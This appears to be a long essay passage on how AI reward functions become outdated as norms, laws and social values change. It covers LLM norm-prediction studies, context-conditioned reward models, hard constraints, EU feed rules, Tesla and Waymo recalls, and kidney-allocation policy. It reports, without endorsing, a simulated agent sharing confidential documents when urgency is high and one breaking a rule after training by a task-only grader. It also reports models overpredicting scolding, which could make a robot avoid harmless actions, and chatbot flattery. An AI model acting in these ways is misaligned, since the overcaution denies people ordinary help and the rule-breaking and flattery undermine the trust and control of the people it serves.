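Language models already have much of the knowledge of social norms that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's robot lacked. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations into 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church. They used ratings from 555 Americans, each of whom had rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), and asked language models to estimate the average rating for each scenario.

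GPT-4.5 came closer to the average ratings than any of the 555 participants. Among later models, Gemini 2.5 Pro came closer than 98.7% of participants, GPT-5 than 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 than 96.0%. The comparison somewhat favours the models, because they were estimating an average while the participants gave their own ratings. Even so, GPT-4.5's estimates accounted for 89% of the variation between scenarios, and they reflected both the situation and the behaviour.

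The mistakes were sometimes large. GPT-4.5 gave reading in church a score of 2.7, compared with a human average of 6.4, and waving to a friend in one's own room a score of 3.0, compared with 7.7. Different models also tended to make the same mistakes, so asking a second model would be a weak check on the first.

A country's average is also easier to match than the norms of a particular community. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) states its main result in its title. The study first tested GPT-5, then repeated the test on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A system that underestimates cultural variation would fill gaps too uniformly, applying the general norm even where there is a local exception.

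Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's proposal also requires predicting how people will react to a breach, and models seem to overestimate how harsh those reactions will be. In *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026), models predicted gossip and verbal confrontation more often than people considered those reactions appropriate. A robot that relied on such predictions might avoid harmless actions because it wrongly predicted that people would scold it.

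Models can also learn a norm but fail to recognise when it applies. *Where Norms and References Collide* (2026) tested whether models could identify the relevant norm from the description of a scene. They succeeded in 44% of cases on average, and the best model, GPT-4.1, succeeded in 57%. GPT-4.1 is an old model, so current systems would probably do better.

None of these tests shows whether a model can pick up a norm that is missing from its training data, as a new norm would be. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, studied this with 48 arbitrary rules, such as replacing "because" with the made-up word "brimble". A small language model joined two others that were discussing difficult exam questions and following a rule it didn't know. Whenever it broke the rule, the others answered only "No response", so it lost the benefit of their reasoning.

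Wynn and colleagues gave the newcomer a record of its last ten discussions, but it rarely followed the rule, even when they used a version of Claude Sonnet. Its accuracy on the questions stayed below 30%. Results improved considerably when they added a separate component to work out the rule and edit the newcomer's answers to fit, though success varied a lot with the type of rule and the model the component used.

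Wynn and colleagues then gave the insiders personal habits that nobody enforced. The newcomer copied the habits along with the rule. In one case the rule was to include a certain symbol, and individual insiders also happened to use a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish". The component's description of the rule listed all four as requirements.

Young children copy pointless actions too, but earlier psychological research found that they do so less when copying has a downside. To test whether models would also copy less, Wynn and colleagues limited answers to 200 words and gave the insiders long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. Accuracy and rule-following both fell by more than half for the model that had done best so far. The rules are artificial, and real norms usually come with more clues about their purpose. But new norms in a real community are also mixed with people's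 habits, and a system that can't tell the two apart will treat habits as rules where its reward function is incomplete.

### Reward models that read the context

A more direct approach is to tell the reward model the context. Pitis and colleagues built a dataset to test whether reward models use this information. Each item has one request, two answers and two contexts that reverse the preference between them, so a model without the context can do no better than chance. In one item, a student wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. An essay with nutritional facts and history is better for a nutrition class, and one about sales and supply chains is better for a business competition.

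The context was either a short criterion ("considers the economic impact") or a scenario describing the user's situation. The table shows how often models chose the right answer.

| | No context | Criterion | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.2% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| Small reward model, before extra training | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| The same model, after training on such reversals | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% |
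| People (100 items) | – | 97% | 95% |

A fixed reward function can therefore reverse its ranking when the context is reversed, as the objection from added inputs requires. The near-perfect scores should be discounted somewhat, because GPT-4 Turbo wrote the items and Pitis and colleagues designed them to be easy once the context was known. On a comparable dataset from other researchers, the retrained model scored 78.7%, up from 67.9% before the extra training.

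Models sometimes ignored the context altogether. Pitis and colleagues took real chatbot conversations in which users had chosen the better of two answers, and told the models to rate bad answers higher. A model that followed this instruction would almost always give the higher rating to the answer the user had rejected. GPT-4 Turbo still rated the user's choice higher 39% of the time, and the retrained model did so 52% of the time. These models date from 2024, and newer ones probably follow such instructions better.

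Getting the context right is a separate problem from using it. Pitis and colleagues prove that a reward model's error is at most the sum of two parts: its error when given the true context, and the change in its scores caused by a wrong guess about the context. Suppose the short answer about burns is really 2 points better in an emergency. Given the true context, the model scores it 1.5 points better, an error of 0.5. If the model wrongly assumes the reader has plenty of time, it scores the short answer 1 point worse, which adds 2.5 points and brings the total error to 3.

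The same pattern appeared in 1,000 of the real conversations. Without any context, the retrained model matched users' choices 77.2% of the time. When GPT-4 guessed a context from the request and the two answers, the match rate rose only to 78.1%. It rose to 90.9% when GPT-4 could also see which answer the user had chosen, but that figure is inflated because a context written this way can reveal the choice. The small gain when GPT-4 couldn't see the choice suggests that the request often doesn't reveal what matters.

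Past choices can help fill in the missing context. Pitis and colleagues invented five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo choose answers as each user would. With no information about the user, the retrained model predicted 53% of these choices on average. A profile inferred from two earlier choices raised this to 64%, and one inferred from 32 choices raised it to 76%. With the true profile, the model predicted 80%. The users were simulated and their tastes never changed, so the experiment shows how quickly a model can learn a stable preference but provides little evidence about changing preferences.

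### Adapting to new people from examples

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, leave out the written profile. Their model takes a few of a person's choices as part of its input and predicts the next one without retraining. They were interested in people whose preferences differ from any in the training data, which is also the situation after a large change of mind.

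A simple model of this kind can provably fail for such people, however many choices it is given. The model averages the choices, weighted by how the options differed, and applies a fixed linear conversion to estimate what the person cares about. But the chance that someone picks an option doesn't rise in proportion to how strongly they prefer it. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, doubling the better option's lead from two points to four raises the chance of picking it only from 88% to 98%. A linear conversion that suits the people in the training data will therefore be wrong for others.

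Sun and colleagues describe this as a fundamental limit of learning from choices alone, but the proof covers only a network with one layer and a linear conversion. If choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, fitting that formula afresh to enough varied choices from the new person would recover their preferences. This would require a new fit for every person and every change of mind, which the method is meant to avoid.

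Their remedy is to record how long each choice takes, since people decide faster when they care more. They use a standard psychological model in which evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold. If each choice is scored as +1 or −1, the strength of a preference equals half the average choice divided by the average time. For the two-point lead, the average choice is 0.76 and the average time is 0.19 units, so the strength is 2. For the four-point lead, the averages are 0.96 and 0.12, so the strength is 4. The estimates are no longer compressed, and a linear conversion works for anybody.

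In a simulation with GPT-2, a small and old language model, accuracy without response times was 92.5% for people like those in the training data and 69.4% for people unlike them. With response times, it was 90.5% and 87.5%. Sun and colleagues also used real data from 42 people choosing between pairs of foods, and kept some participants out of training. After 16 example choices, accuracy for these new people was 63.1% without response times and 70.5% with them. This is a modest gain in a small study, and the model also had each participant's ratings of the foods, which a chatbot would lack. Response times are also hard to measure reliably outside a laboratory, and people comparing two long answers spend much of the time reading.

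In both lines of work, the reward model's weights stay fixed after training, and new information arrives through its inputs. Someone still has to supply that information and keep it up to date. If the model is given sixteen choices that a person made before changing their mind, it will predict what they used to want.

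## Rules that change after training

When the town lowers its speed limit for delivery robots from 5 km/h to 4 km/h at the start of 2028, customers will still want fast deliveries, so the robot can't learn the new limit from their recent choices. A reward function learned from customers can therefore become outdated even if their preferences stay the same.

Unlike a preference, a speed limit also can't be traded off against other benefits. A customer who likes considerate robots may still accept a little rudeness in return for a much faster delivery, but a robot doing 5 km/h breaks the limit whether it is carrying pizza or insulin, unless the law contains an exception. The limit also ends at the town boundary, so two identical robots a street apart may have to behave differently.

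Autili and colleagues borrow two terms for this from the philosopher Luciano Floridi. *Hard ethics* covers what law, regulation and safety require, such as the airspace rules for their drone, and *soft ethics* covers the choices that remain. The boundary is not always sharp, because some laws require weighing competing considerations. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, describes two duties under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Article 34 requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their systems create, and Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against those risks, a standard that engineers can't write as a fixed limit such as a speed cap.

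### Penalties and hard limits

The simplest way to add the speed limit to the robot's reward is to subtract points for breaking it. Suppose the penalty is 20 points per trip, the robot can arrive on time only by speeding, and late deliveries earn nothing. If delivering groceries on time earns 5 points, speeding yields 5 − 20 = −15, and the robot keeps to the limit. If delivering medicine on time earns 30 points, speeding yields 30 − 20 = +10, and the robot breaks the law. With this penalty, the robot speeds whenever arriving on time earns more than 20 points.

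Raising the penalty to 100 points stops the robot from speeding to deliver one box of medicine, but not to deliver four, which are worth 120 points together. A finite penalty works if it exceeds the most the robot could ever gain by speeding. The designers therefore have to know that maximum and check it again whenever they add a new kind of delivery.

A *hard constraint* avoids this calculation. The designers remove speeds above 4 km/h from the available actions, and the robot maximises its reward using the rest. It obeys the cap even when this makes the medicine late, whether punctuality was worth 30 points or 3,000. If the cap changes, the policy may need retraining to plan well at the new speed.

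Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, prove a general version of the pricing problem. Their agent chooses between completing a task and following a rule of conduct, for example when someone asks it to share a confidential document. It weighs the urgency of the request, u, against the sensitivity of the document, c, using fixed weights, and shares the document with probability sigmoid(w₁u − w₂c). If w₁ is positive, this probability approaches 1 as u grows, even for documents that people never want shared.

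Brennan and colleagues then simulated 144 situations in which people never approved of the task action when c was 2 or more. The best-fitting weights were 2.18 for u and 2.98 for c. With these weights, an agent holding a document of sensitivity c = 2.5 has a 0.5% chance of sharing it when the urgency u is 1, a 29% chance when u is 3, and a 97% chance when u is 5.

Setting w₁ to zero prevents urgency from justifying a violation. But the agent then shares each document with a probability of at most 50%, even harmless ones that people nearly always want shared. Because the same two weights apply to every document, the agent cannot respond to urgency for ordinary documents and ignore it for secret ones. The proof covers only weighted sums of this kind. A designer could avoid the problem by writing a separate case for secret documents, which amounts to a hard constraint.

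### Recommendation feeds in the EU

Article 38 of the Digital Services Act (text available in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*) is a new rule for systems that were already running. For each recommender system, the largest platforms must offer at least one option that doesn't use profiling, the automated processing of personal data to predict things such as someone's interests.

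The Act began to apply fully to the first of these platforms in late August 2023. TikTok (2023) announced that users in Europe could turn off personalisation. They would then see videos popular locally or worldwide, and posts from people they followed would appear in chronological order. Clegg (2023), in *New Features and Additional Transparency Measures*, announced new user options at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram.

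Both companies kept their personalised feeds and offered an alternative beside them. A chronological feed needs no reward function because it orders posts by time. Article 38 therefore required the platforms to let users avoid the existing objective, but it didn't require anyone to revise a reward function.

When users of Meta's app chose a feed that wasn't based on profiling, the app went back to the profiled feed after they closed it, the European Audiovisual Observatory notes. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued, and on 2 October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to remember users' choices and make the alternative feeds easier to find. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) reports that Meta said such radical changes would take at least six to twelve months. Meta made them on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling, for all but about 4% of users,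 who had to wait until at least mid-March while Meta dealt with bugs.

The ruling did not change the Act's wording, but a court had now decided what the Act required of Meta's design. The changes apply only to users in the Netherlands, so Facebook works differently there than in the rest of the EU, although the same law applies. The changes may also be temporary, as Fabbri reports that Meta has appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court and could restore the earlier version if it wins. Meta says it complies with the Act and will contest the ruling in full proceedings, according to Reuters' *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds* (2026).

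The judges also had to decide how large a penalty to set. The district court set it at €100,000 for each day of disobedience, up to €5 million. Meta would have reached that limit in 50 days, and further delay would then have cost it nothing more under the order. In *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found the limit too weak an incentive, given Meta's finances, and doubled it, though Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million.

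The appeal judgment doesn't discuss how Meta trains its profiled feeds, and its reasoning doesn't depend on a learned reward. A newer case more directly concerns a feed's objective. On 6 November 2026, the European Commission objected to "rabbit holes" in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*. The more a user interacts with one type of video, the more TikTok's feed recommends similar ones, including videos about sadness or body image. Isola explains that the finding rests on the duties to assess and reduce risks, which don't prescribe a particular ranking. The finding is also preliminary, so TikTok doesn't have to change anything yet. If the Commission confirms it, offering a second feed may not be enough, because the Commission objects to what the personalised feed recommends.

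### Driving software and old traffic laws

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) publishes the filings in which manufacturers explain their recalls. Some of these recalls changed how a car balances making progress with following traffic rules, though the rules were old.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), Tesla describes a deliberate feature called "rolling stop", which it released in October 2020 to drivers testing its Full Self-Driving software. The feature let a car roll through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph if seven conditions held. For instance, the driver had to have enabled the feature, the car had to detect no relevant traffic, cyclists or pedestrians nearby, and every road into the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

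Many human drivers roll through empty junctions, and Tesla's conditions are a fair attempt to describe when those drivers would think it harmless. But a stop sign requires a full stop. After two meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, Tesla decided to disable the feature in 53,822 cars through a software update, although it knew of no collisions. The duty to stop long predated the software, so this was a change in enforcement. The conditions were also explicit, and the filing doesn't mention a learned reward. Disabling the feature did not guarantee full stops. Fortune (2023) reported that a recall of nearly 363,000 Teslas a year later again involved cars not coming to a complete stop.

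A software update in August 2025 brought two priorities for Waymo's driverless taxis into conflict. The cars were supposed to stay stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, as Texas law requires, and to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The update changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. It then determined that some cars that had stopped for a school bus were in the bus's way, and they drove on. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo says that the feature for avoiding blocking other vehicles had been present earlier without causing this fault. In one incident NHTSA described when it opened an investigation, a car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and past its stop arm, close to students who were getting off.

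A change elsewhere in the software gave an old priority a new effect, although neither the law nor the feature for keeping out of the way had changed. Waymo counted 12 citations between late September and mid-November 2025. By 17 November it had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles so that they no longer prioritized clearing the way over staying where they were. It is unclear from the filing whether the system had learned its priorities from data or Waymo had written them by hand.

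Correcting the priority didn't end the violations. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a later incident. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and prompted a remote worker in Michigan to confirm whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. A hard constraint would have failed too, because it can apply only when the system identifies a school bus with active signals.

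NHTSA is now checking whether the update worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported on 9 November that most of the incidents took place after Waymo said it had finished the repair. Waymo responded that it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

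A different Waymo recall shows a cruder use of hard limits. In spring 2026, several of its cars drove into freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says the cars may have put too much priority on avoiding other hazards or failed to recognise the zone. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it looked for the cause, and began to lift the restriction on 25 June, nine days after it started installing new software. The company lost freeway trips in the meantime, but it could make the cars safer without first finding the right weights.

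The new rules in these cases all come from the Digital Services Act, and none of the cases shows a platform revising a learned reward to comply. The driving recalls are good evidence that companies have to revise the priorities of deployed systems, but weak evidence that a change in the law makes a learned reward outdated, since every car had broken a rule older than its software.

### The case for a fixed objective

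Waymo's August 2025 release also supports the case for leaving a working system alone, because a change to the prediction software led to illegal driving within weeks. Meta's court-ordered changes to its feeds introduced bugs too. Every revision of an objective risks introducing new faults, even when it brings the system up to date.

A system that stays the same between releases is also easier to inspect, because earlier test results still apply. Waymo could identify the faulty cars by their software version and give them all the same repair. If each car had been adjusting its own priorities from day to day, investigators would have had no single version to test, and an auditor's certificate might have been out of date when it was issued. Tesla's explicit conditions similarly gave the company and the regulator something definite to discuss.

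Continued learning can also make a system less likely to follow a rule it used to follow. Brennan and colleagues model an agent that counts how often, in each situation, people rewarded completing the task and how often they rewarded following the rule, then chooses between the two in roughly those proportions. Suppose it has met one situation 100 times, and people rewarded following the rule every time. Developers then train it further with an automatic grader that checks only whether it completed the task. After 100 more encounters, it breaks the rule half the time. An inspector who checked one decision per encounter would probably have seen a violation within the first 12 encounters of the new training.

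An agent that weighs all its past results equally would also be slow to follow a new law. After 1,000 encounters under the old rule, it would need about 1,000 under the new one before it complied half the time. An agent that moves a tenth of the way towards each new result would reach that point after about seven encounters, but it would lose a good rule just as quickly. Equal weighting is an idealisation. Of the five small neural networks that Brennan and colleagues trained, only the one that predicted which action people would reward and kept its whole history came close to people's trade-offs. Still, gradual learning is a poor way to teach an agent a law with a start date when somebody can write the law in directly.

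The drawback of a built-in rule is that it may be wrong. Brennan and colleagues compared rules of different strengths over 139 encounters with one situation. The second column of the table shows the results when people never want the forbidden action. The third shows the results when people want it 5% of the time, and a group of 100 copies of the agent dies out if no copy takes the action when people want it.

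| Strength of the built-in rule | Expected violations if the rule is right | Chance that the group survives if the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 4.5 | 92% |
| Strong, like 10,000 earlier encounters | 0.014 | 0.1% |
| Absolute | 0 | 0.1% |

The last column exaggerates the danger, because few companies would withdraw a product the first time it refused a reasonable request. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that when a refusal does less harm, always following the rule can be best even if people occasionally want an exception. They recommend prohibitions for cases where the right conduct is well established and violations do serious harm, and learning for cases where people's judgements are uncertain or may change.

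These arguments favour keeping an objective fixed between releases, with developers choosing when to revise it, but they give little support to never revising it. For example, if the speed limit for a robot drops to 4 km/h, a certificate for driving at 5 km/h is no longer useful.

### Approving changes in advance

US car regulators mostly deal with faulty software after it is on the road, through recalls. Many medical devices need authorisation before sale, so an AI device that improves with new data could need a fresh application for each significant change. Since December 2022, US law has let manufacturers avoid these repeat applications by submitting a *predetermined change control plan* with the original one. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises the plan, later changes that follow it need no new application.

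Under the FDA's final guidance from December 2024, a manufacturer's plan for an AI device should describe the intended modifications, set out how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. For example, a plan for software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans might allow retraining on images from new scanners, provided that the new version passes a specified accuracy test. If hospitals later decided to accept more missed strokes in exchange for fewer false alarms, the developer would probably need a new review, unless the plan had covered that trade-off.

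The EU's AI Act (2024) requires a new assessment of a high-risk system, such as one used in hiring, after a *substantial modification*. This is a change made after the system goes on the market that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alters its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn in use, changes that the provider specified and documented at the start do not count as substantial modifications.

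The EU AI Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most duties on high-risk AI systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, in most cases until December 2027 at the latest. Regulators therefore have little experience of deciding which changes to a system are substantial.

Both systems favour developers who can describe a change before it happens. An announced cut in a speed limit is easy to describe, including the date and the new limit. If attitudes to robots on pavements shift unexpectedly, the developer may have to apply again, and the old objective may stay in use until the new one is approved.

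## Social values that change over time

Unlike a new speed limit, a change in attitudes has no start date, so developers have to infer the change from surveys, ratings or complaints. These figures can also shift for other reasons. For example, a town might ask residents whether delivery robots should always give way to pedestrians and find that 60% say yes in 2026 but only 50% in 2028, even though attitudes haven't changed.

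Suppose the share of residents who want limits on delivery robots falls from 60% to 50% between one year's survey and the next. Residents may have changed their values and now care more about quick deliveries. Or they may want the same things as before but have new information, for instance that the robots have never injured anyone. The survey may also have reached different people. If 40% of younger residents and 70% of older ones want limits in both years, the total falls by this much when the younger share of respondents rises from one third to two thirds, although nobody has changed their mind. The drop may also be due to chance. With 100 respondents each year, a gap of ten points or more in either direction would appear about one time in six even if opinion had stayed at 55%.

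A reward model trained on these answers would shift by the same amount whatever the cause, but the right response differs:

| Cause of the shift | How to check for it | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Ask the same people again, with the same facts in front of them | The reward |
| New information | Compare people who have heard the news with people who haven't | The system's predictions, and any part of the reward that relied on the old belief |
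| Different respondents | Compare answers within each age group | How much each group counts, once somebody has decided that |
| Noise | Ask the same people twice on the same day | Nothing |

### Answers that change within days

*Moral Change or Noise?* measured how much people's moral judgements vary over a period too short for society to change. The study asked members of the US public to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including time on the waiting list, dependent children, past violent crimes and the years of life a transplant would add. Participants made 60 choices per session and could complete up to five sessions within about two weeks.

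Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise them. In one of the easier pairs, patient A would gain 15 years of life and patient B only 10, but everything else favoured B. For example, B had waited seven years and A had waited one, and A had two convictions for violent crime while B had none. In the hardest pairs, four facts favoured each patient.

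The results cover the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. For each repeated pair, the researchers identified the patient each participant usually chose and counted how often that participant chose the other one. On average, participants did this between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and more often when the trade-offs were harder. People who drop out or fail attention checks are probably less consistent, so the figures for the general public may be higher.

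This measure can't distinguish a change of mind from noise. Someone who chose A five times, thought it over and then chose B five times would have the same score as someone who alternated between them. It would help to compare how often a person's two answers within a session differ with how often their answers from different sessions differ, because noise affects both rates equally and drift mainly affects the second.

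Some other results do suggest drift. The researchers fitted a simple statistical model to each participant's choices in each session, and models from sessions further apart agreed slightly less often. The correlation between time apart and agreement was only −0.12, but noise alone would produce no correlation.

Unstable participants were also harder to predict. *Moral Change or Noise?* gives the increase in error as 5–16% in its introduction, but the detailed results show that these are percentage points. Neural networks each trained on one person's choices made 16 more mistakes per 100 predictions for the 153 least stable participants than for the 147 most stable. For a version of GPT-2 trained on everyone's choices together, the difference was 5 per 100, though this model made more mistakes than the individual models in every group. Part of the gap is unavoidable because no model can predict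 random choices. However, in three of the four tests, the individual models made more mistakes on the least stable participants as time passed after training. Noise alone wouldn't cause that increase, though participants' growing boredom might.

None of this is evidence of social change. People who completed all five sessions took an average of about 201 hours from start to finish, or a little over eight days. Their changes also may not have shifted the group's overall preferences. If a tenth of participants switch from A to B and another tenth switch from B to A, the overall vote stays the same.

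### Opinion over decades

Surveys that repeat a question over many years give better evidence about society. In 1996, 27% of US adults told Gallup that same-sex marriage should be legal (Fortune, 2026). Support peaked at 71% in 2022 and 2023, a rise of 44 points in 26 years, or about 1.7 points a year.

Many people must have changed their minds for support for same-sex marriage to rise as much as it did between 1996 and 2022. Adults under 44 in 2022, who were children or not yet born in 1996, made up roughly 45% of all adults. If all of them had supported same-sex marriage and older people had kept their 1996 views, support would have reached only about 60%. The polls don't show why people changed their minds. Some may have revised their values, while others may have always valued commitment and family and learned from a gay relative or colleague that same-sex relationships had both.

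Even a change as fast as 1.7 points a year is small compared with the noise in a single survey. Two polls of 1,000 people can easily differ by four points by chance, so it takes two or three years before a pair of polls reliably shows any movement. A developer who retrained a reward model every month on a few hundred new judgements would mostly be fitting it to noise.

The trend then reversed, and support had fallen to 65% in May 2026, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Support for same-sex marriage hits new low, poll shows* (2026). A developer who had extended the earlier trend from 2022 would have expected about 78%. The six-point fall is slightly larger than chance would usually produce, although measuring from the highest figures in a series tends to exaggerate a decline. Star Observer's *Support For Same-Sex Marriage Drops In The US After Years Of Growth* attributes most of the fall to Republicans,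 37% of whom now support same-sex marriage, while the views of Democrats and independents have hardly changed. These party figures combine changes in people's views with changes in who belongs to each party.

Some moral judgements change much more than others. About 40% of Americans told Gallup in 2001 that gay and lesbian relations were morally acceptable, and the figure rose by nearly 30 points over the next two decades before falling to 62%. In the same surveys, fewer than one in ten Americans called extramarital affairs acceptable in 2001, and the share was still only about one in ten two decades later. A reward function based on opinion in 2001 would have become badly outdated on the first question but remained accurate on the second, so developers can't assume that all the values in a reward function will become outdated at the same time.

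### Race in kidney function estimates

People often revise their values and their factual beliefs together. A well-documented example involves a formula that US hospitals used to decide when patients began accruing waiting time for a kidney transplant. The formula was fixed and involved no learned reward, but hospitals kept using it for years after many doctors had rejected its assumptions.

Doctors estimate how quickly the kidneys filter blood from the level of creatinine, a waste product, in a blood sample. A widely used formula from 2009 raised the estimate by 16% for patients recorded as Black. An adult on the transplant list starts to earn waiting time when the estimate falls to 20 millilitres a minute or when dialysis begins, and more waiting time generally means an earlier transplant. With the adjustment, a Black patient's estimate might be 22 instead of 19, so that patient would earn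 no waiting time before dialysis, while a white patient of the same age and sex with the same blood result would.

*Establish OPTN Requirement for Race-Neutral Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate (eGFR) Calculations* (Poff, 2022) gives several reasons why the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for the list, banned the adjustment. Some concerned the evidence. The 1999 study behind an earlier version of the adjustment had only 197 Black participants, who did not represent the wider Black population, and researchers had lacked data on diet and medication, which also affect creatinine. Other reasons concerned how medicine should treat race. The proposal calls race a social construct and a poor proxy for genetic difference, and criticizes the calculators for offering only "Black" and "Not Black", with no option for people of mixed race. A practical reason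 was that, in September 2021, a task force had recommended a new formula without race.

Better measurement alone could have justified the new formula, even if views on what makes a waiting list fair had not changed. The ban took effect on 27 July 2022 but applied only to new estimates, so patients already on the list were still credited with the shorter waiting times the old formula had given them. The OPTN then had to decide whether to compensate them, and that decision depended more on values than the change of formula did.

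Its committees first proposed making it voluntary for hospitals to correct these waiting times, because they expected objections to the extra work. Poff's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Filtration Rate* (2022) reports that the public response overwhelmingly favoured compulsory corrections, so that a patient's correction wouldn't depend on whether their hospital took part. The board agreed unanimously in December 2022, and the policy took effect on 5 January 2023, according to OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations*. Hospitals had until 3 January 2024 to review their lists.

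*1 Year Waiting Time Modification Monitoring Report* (Howell, 2024) found that 13,528 patients had received a waiting time correction by that date. The median gain was 1.7 years of waiting time and the largest was 21 years. Of the patients with corrections, 2,867 had received a transplant. All 230 active kidney programmes confirmed they had finished their reviews.

Corrections continued after the deadline. Khazanchi and colleagues counted 21,119 patients by June 2025, in a study that HealthDay (2026) reported. Transplants for Black patients rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the policy began. The change for everyone else was 0.6, which was too small to distinguish from chance, so a general rise in transplants is unlikely to explain the increase for Black patients. However, the policy didn't equalise access, as white patients still had the highest transplant rate (The Philadelphia Inquirer,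 2026).

Some patients could not benefit from a correction because it requires old laboratory results. At one hospital, 104 of 274 eligible patients had no suitable record, according to *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*. An AI company trying to undo the effects of an outdated reward would face the same difficulty if it had kept the system's decisions but not the information they were based on.

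The old adjustment is also still used elsewhere. In June 2026, almost four years after the ban, the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and several pharmacy organisations were still calling for a switch to race-free estimates in decisions about medication. Poff (2025) explains in *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* that hospitals also have to keep checking newly registered patients for lost waiting time.

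### Which changes should a system follow?

Even if developers can tell that people's judgements have really changed, they must still decide whether the system should change too, since people also revise their judgements because they are tired or have been misled.

The kidney experiment shows a small version of this problem. Over the sessions, the participants with the most consistent answers relied more and more on the one fact that mattered most to them. They may have been tired and looking for a shortcut, in which case a system should learn from their earlier, more careful choices. Or practice may have helped them work out what they thought, in which case it should learn from the later ones. *Moral Change or Noise?* concludes that choices alone can't show which explanation is right and that researchers need to ask people for their reasons.

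Fatigue is the easiest cause of a preference change to rule out, because developers can repeat the question when people have rested. Propaganda is harder to rule out. If residents turn against delivery robots because of a false rumour that the robots film inside homes, correcting the rumour should restore some of their support. But a campaign that works through fear or group loyalty may contain no false claim to correct.

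A majority could come to care less about an unpopular minority even after long reflection and with accurate information, so these conditions don't rule out moral decline. To call the change a decline, a developer needs a moral standard that doesn't come from survey results, and people disagree about what that standard should be. People who consider the rise in support for same-sex marriage moral progress will probably regard the recent fall as a step backwards, while many opponents will take the opposite view.

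If a developer lets an AI system follow only the changes in social values that the developer approves of, the system stays tied to the developer's own values, even if it keeps adjusting on smaller matters. But a developer who follows every change has no grounds for refusing when a majority wants to mistreat someone. A reasonable compromise is to judge a change mainly by whether people had accurate information, time to think and the freedom to disagree as their values changed. This is harder to judge when the AI system itself helped cause the change.

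Designers could also make some protections, such as equal treatment, hard constraints that a shift in opinion can't remove. But a constraint that matched majority opinion in 1996 would have excluded same-sex couples from marriage.

Waiting to see whether a change lasts protects a system against noise and short-lived campaigns, but the delay harms people affected by the old values. The harm is small when a film recommender is slow to notice a new taste, but delay could leave a Black kidney patient without a transplant for years.

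### Asking again after people have used an answer

Most feedback on chatbots comes immediately after an answer, before anybody has relied on it. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, propose collecting feedback again later. Their browser extension, BITE, detects chatbot conversations on nine everyday topics, such as travel, shopping and homework, and prompts the user to rate the answer on a five-point scale for qualities including accuracy, relevance and trust. It then searches for an email on the same topic that shares enough words with the conversation, such as a hotel booking after a request for travel advice. When it finds one, it shows the user the original answer and prompts them to rate it again. It can also request a list of the websites the user visited in between, but this history stays on the user's computer unless they agree to share it.

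Eight people used BITE for two weeks and rated 71 answers twice, on average 44 hours apart. They changed their trust rating for 40 answers and lowered it for 32 of those. Trust ratings fell by an average of 0.38 points, and chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 4.5% of the time (p = 0.045). Average ratings of accuracy, relevance and clarity also fell, but not by statistically significant amounts. The evidence that trust fell is also weak, because the researchers tested five qualities and many of the ratings came from the same few people.

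The interviews suggest that most of these revisions came from new information. One participant had confidently passed on a chatbot's description of a workplace policy, then learned from a colleague that the policy had been repealed. Another followed a chatbot's recipe, had to look for help on YouTube and ended up with less food than expected. Both had wanted a correct and useful answer from the start. The second participant also said that the study's repeated questions had made them more wary of the chatbot's flattery. This is closer to a change in standards, but the study helped cause it.

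BITE doesn't retrain the chatbot, and Gebreegziabher and colleagues don't decide which of the two ratings should count. Delayed ratings could still improve a reward model by penalising answers that look good but fail in use. Detecting a change in values would take much longer, because the same people would have to judge the same answers months or years apart and repeat some judgments on the same day to measure noise.

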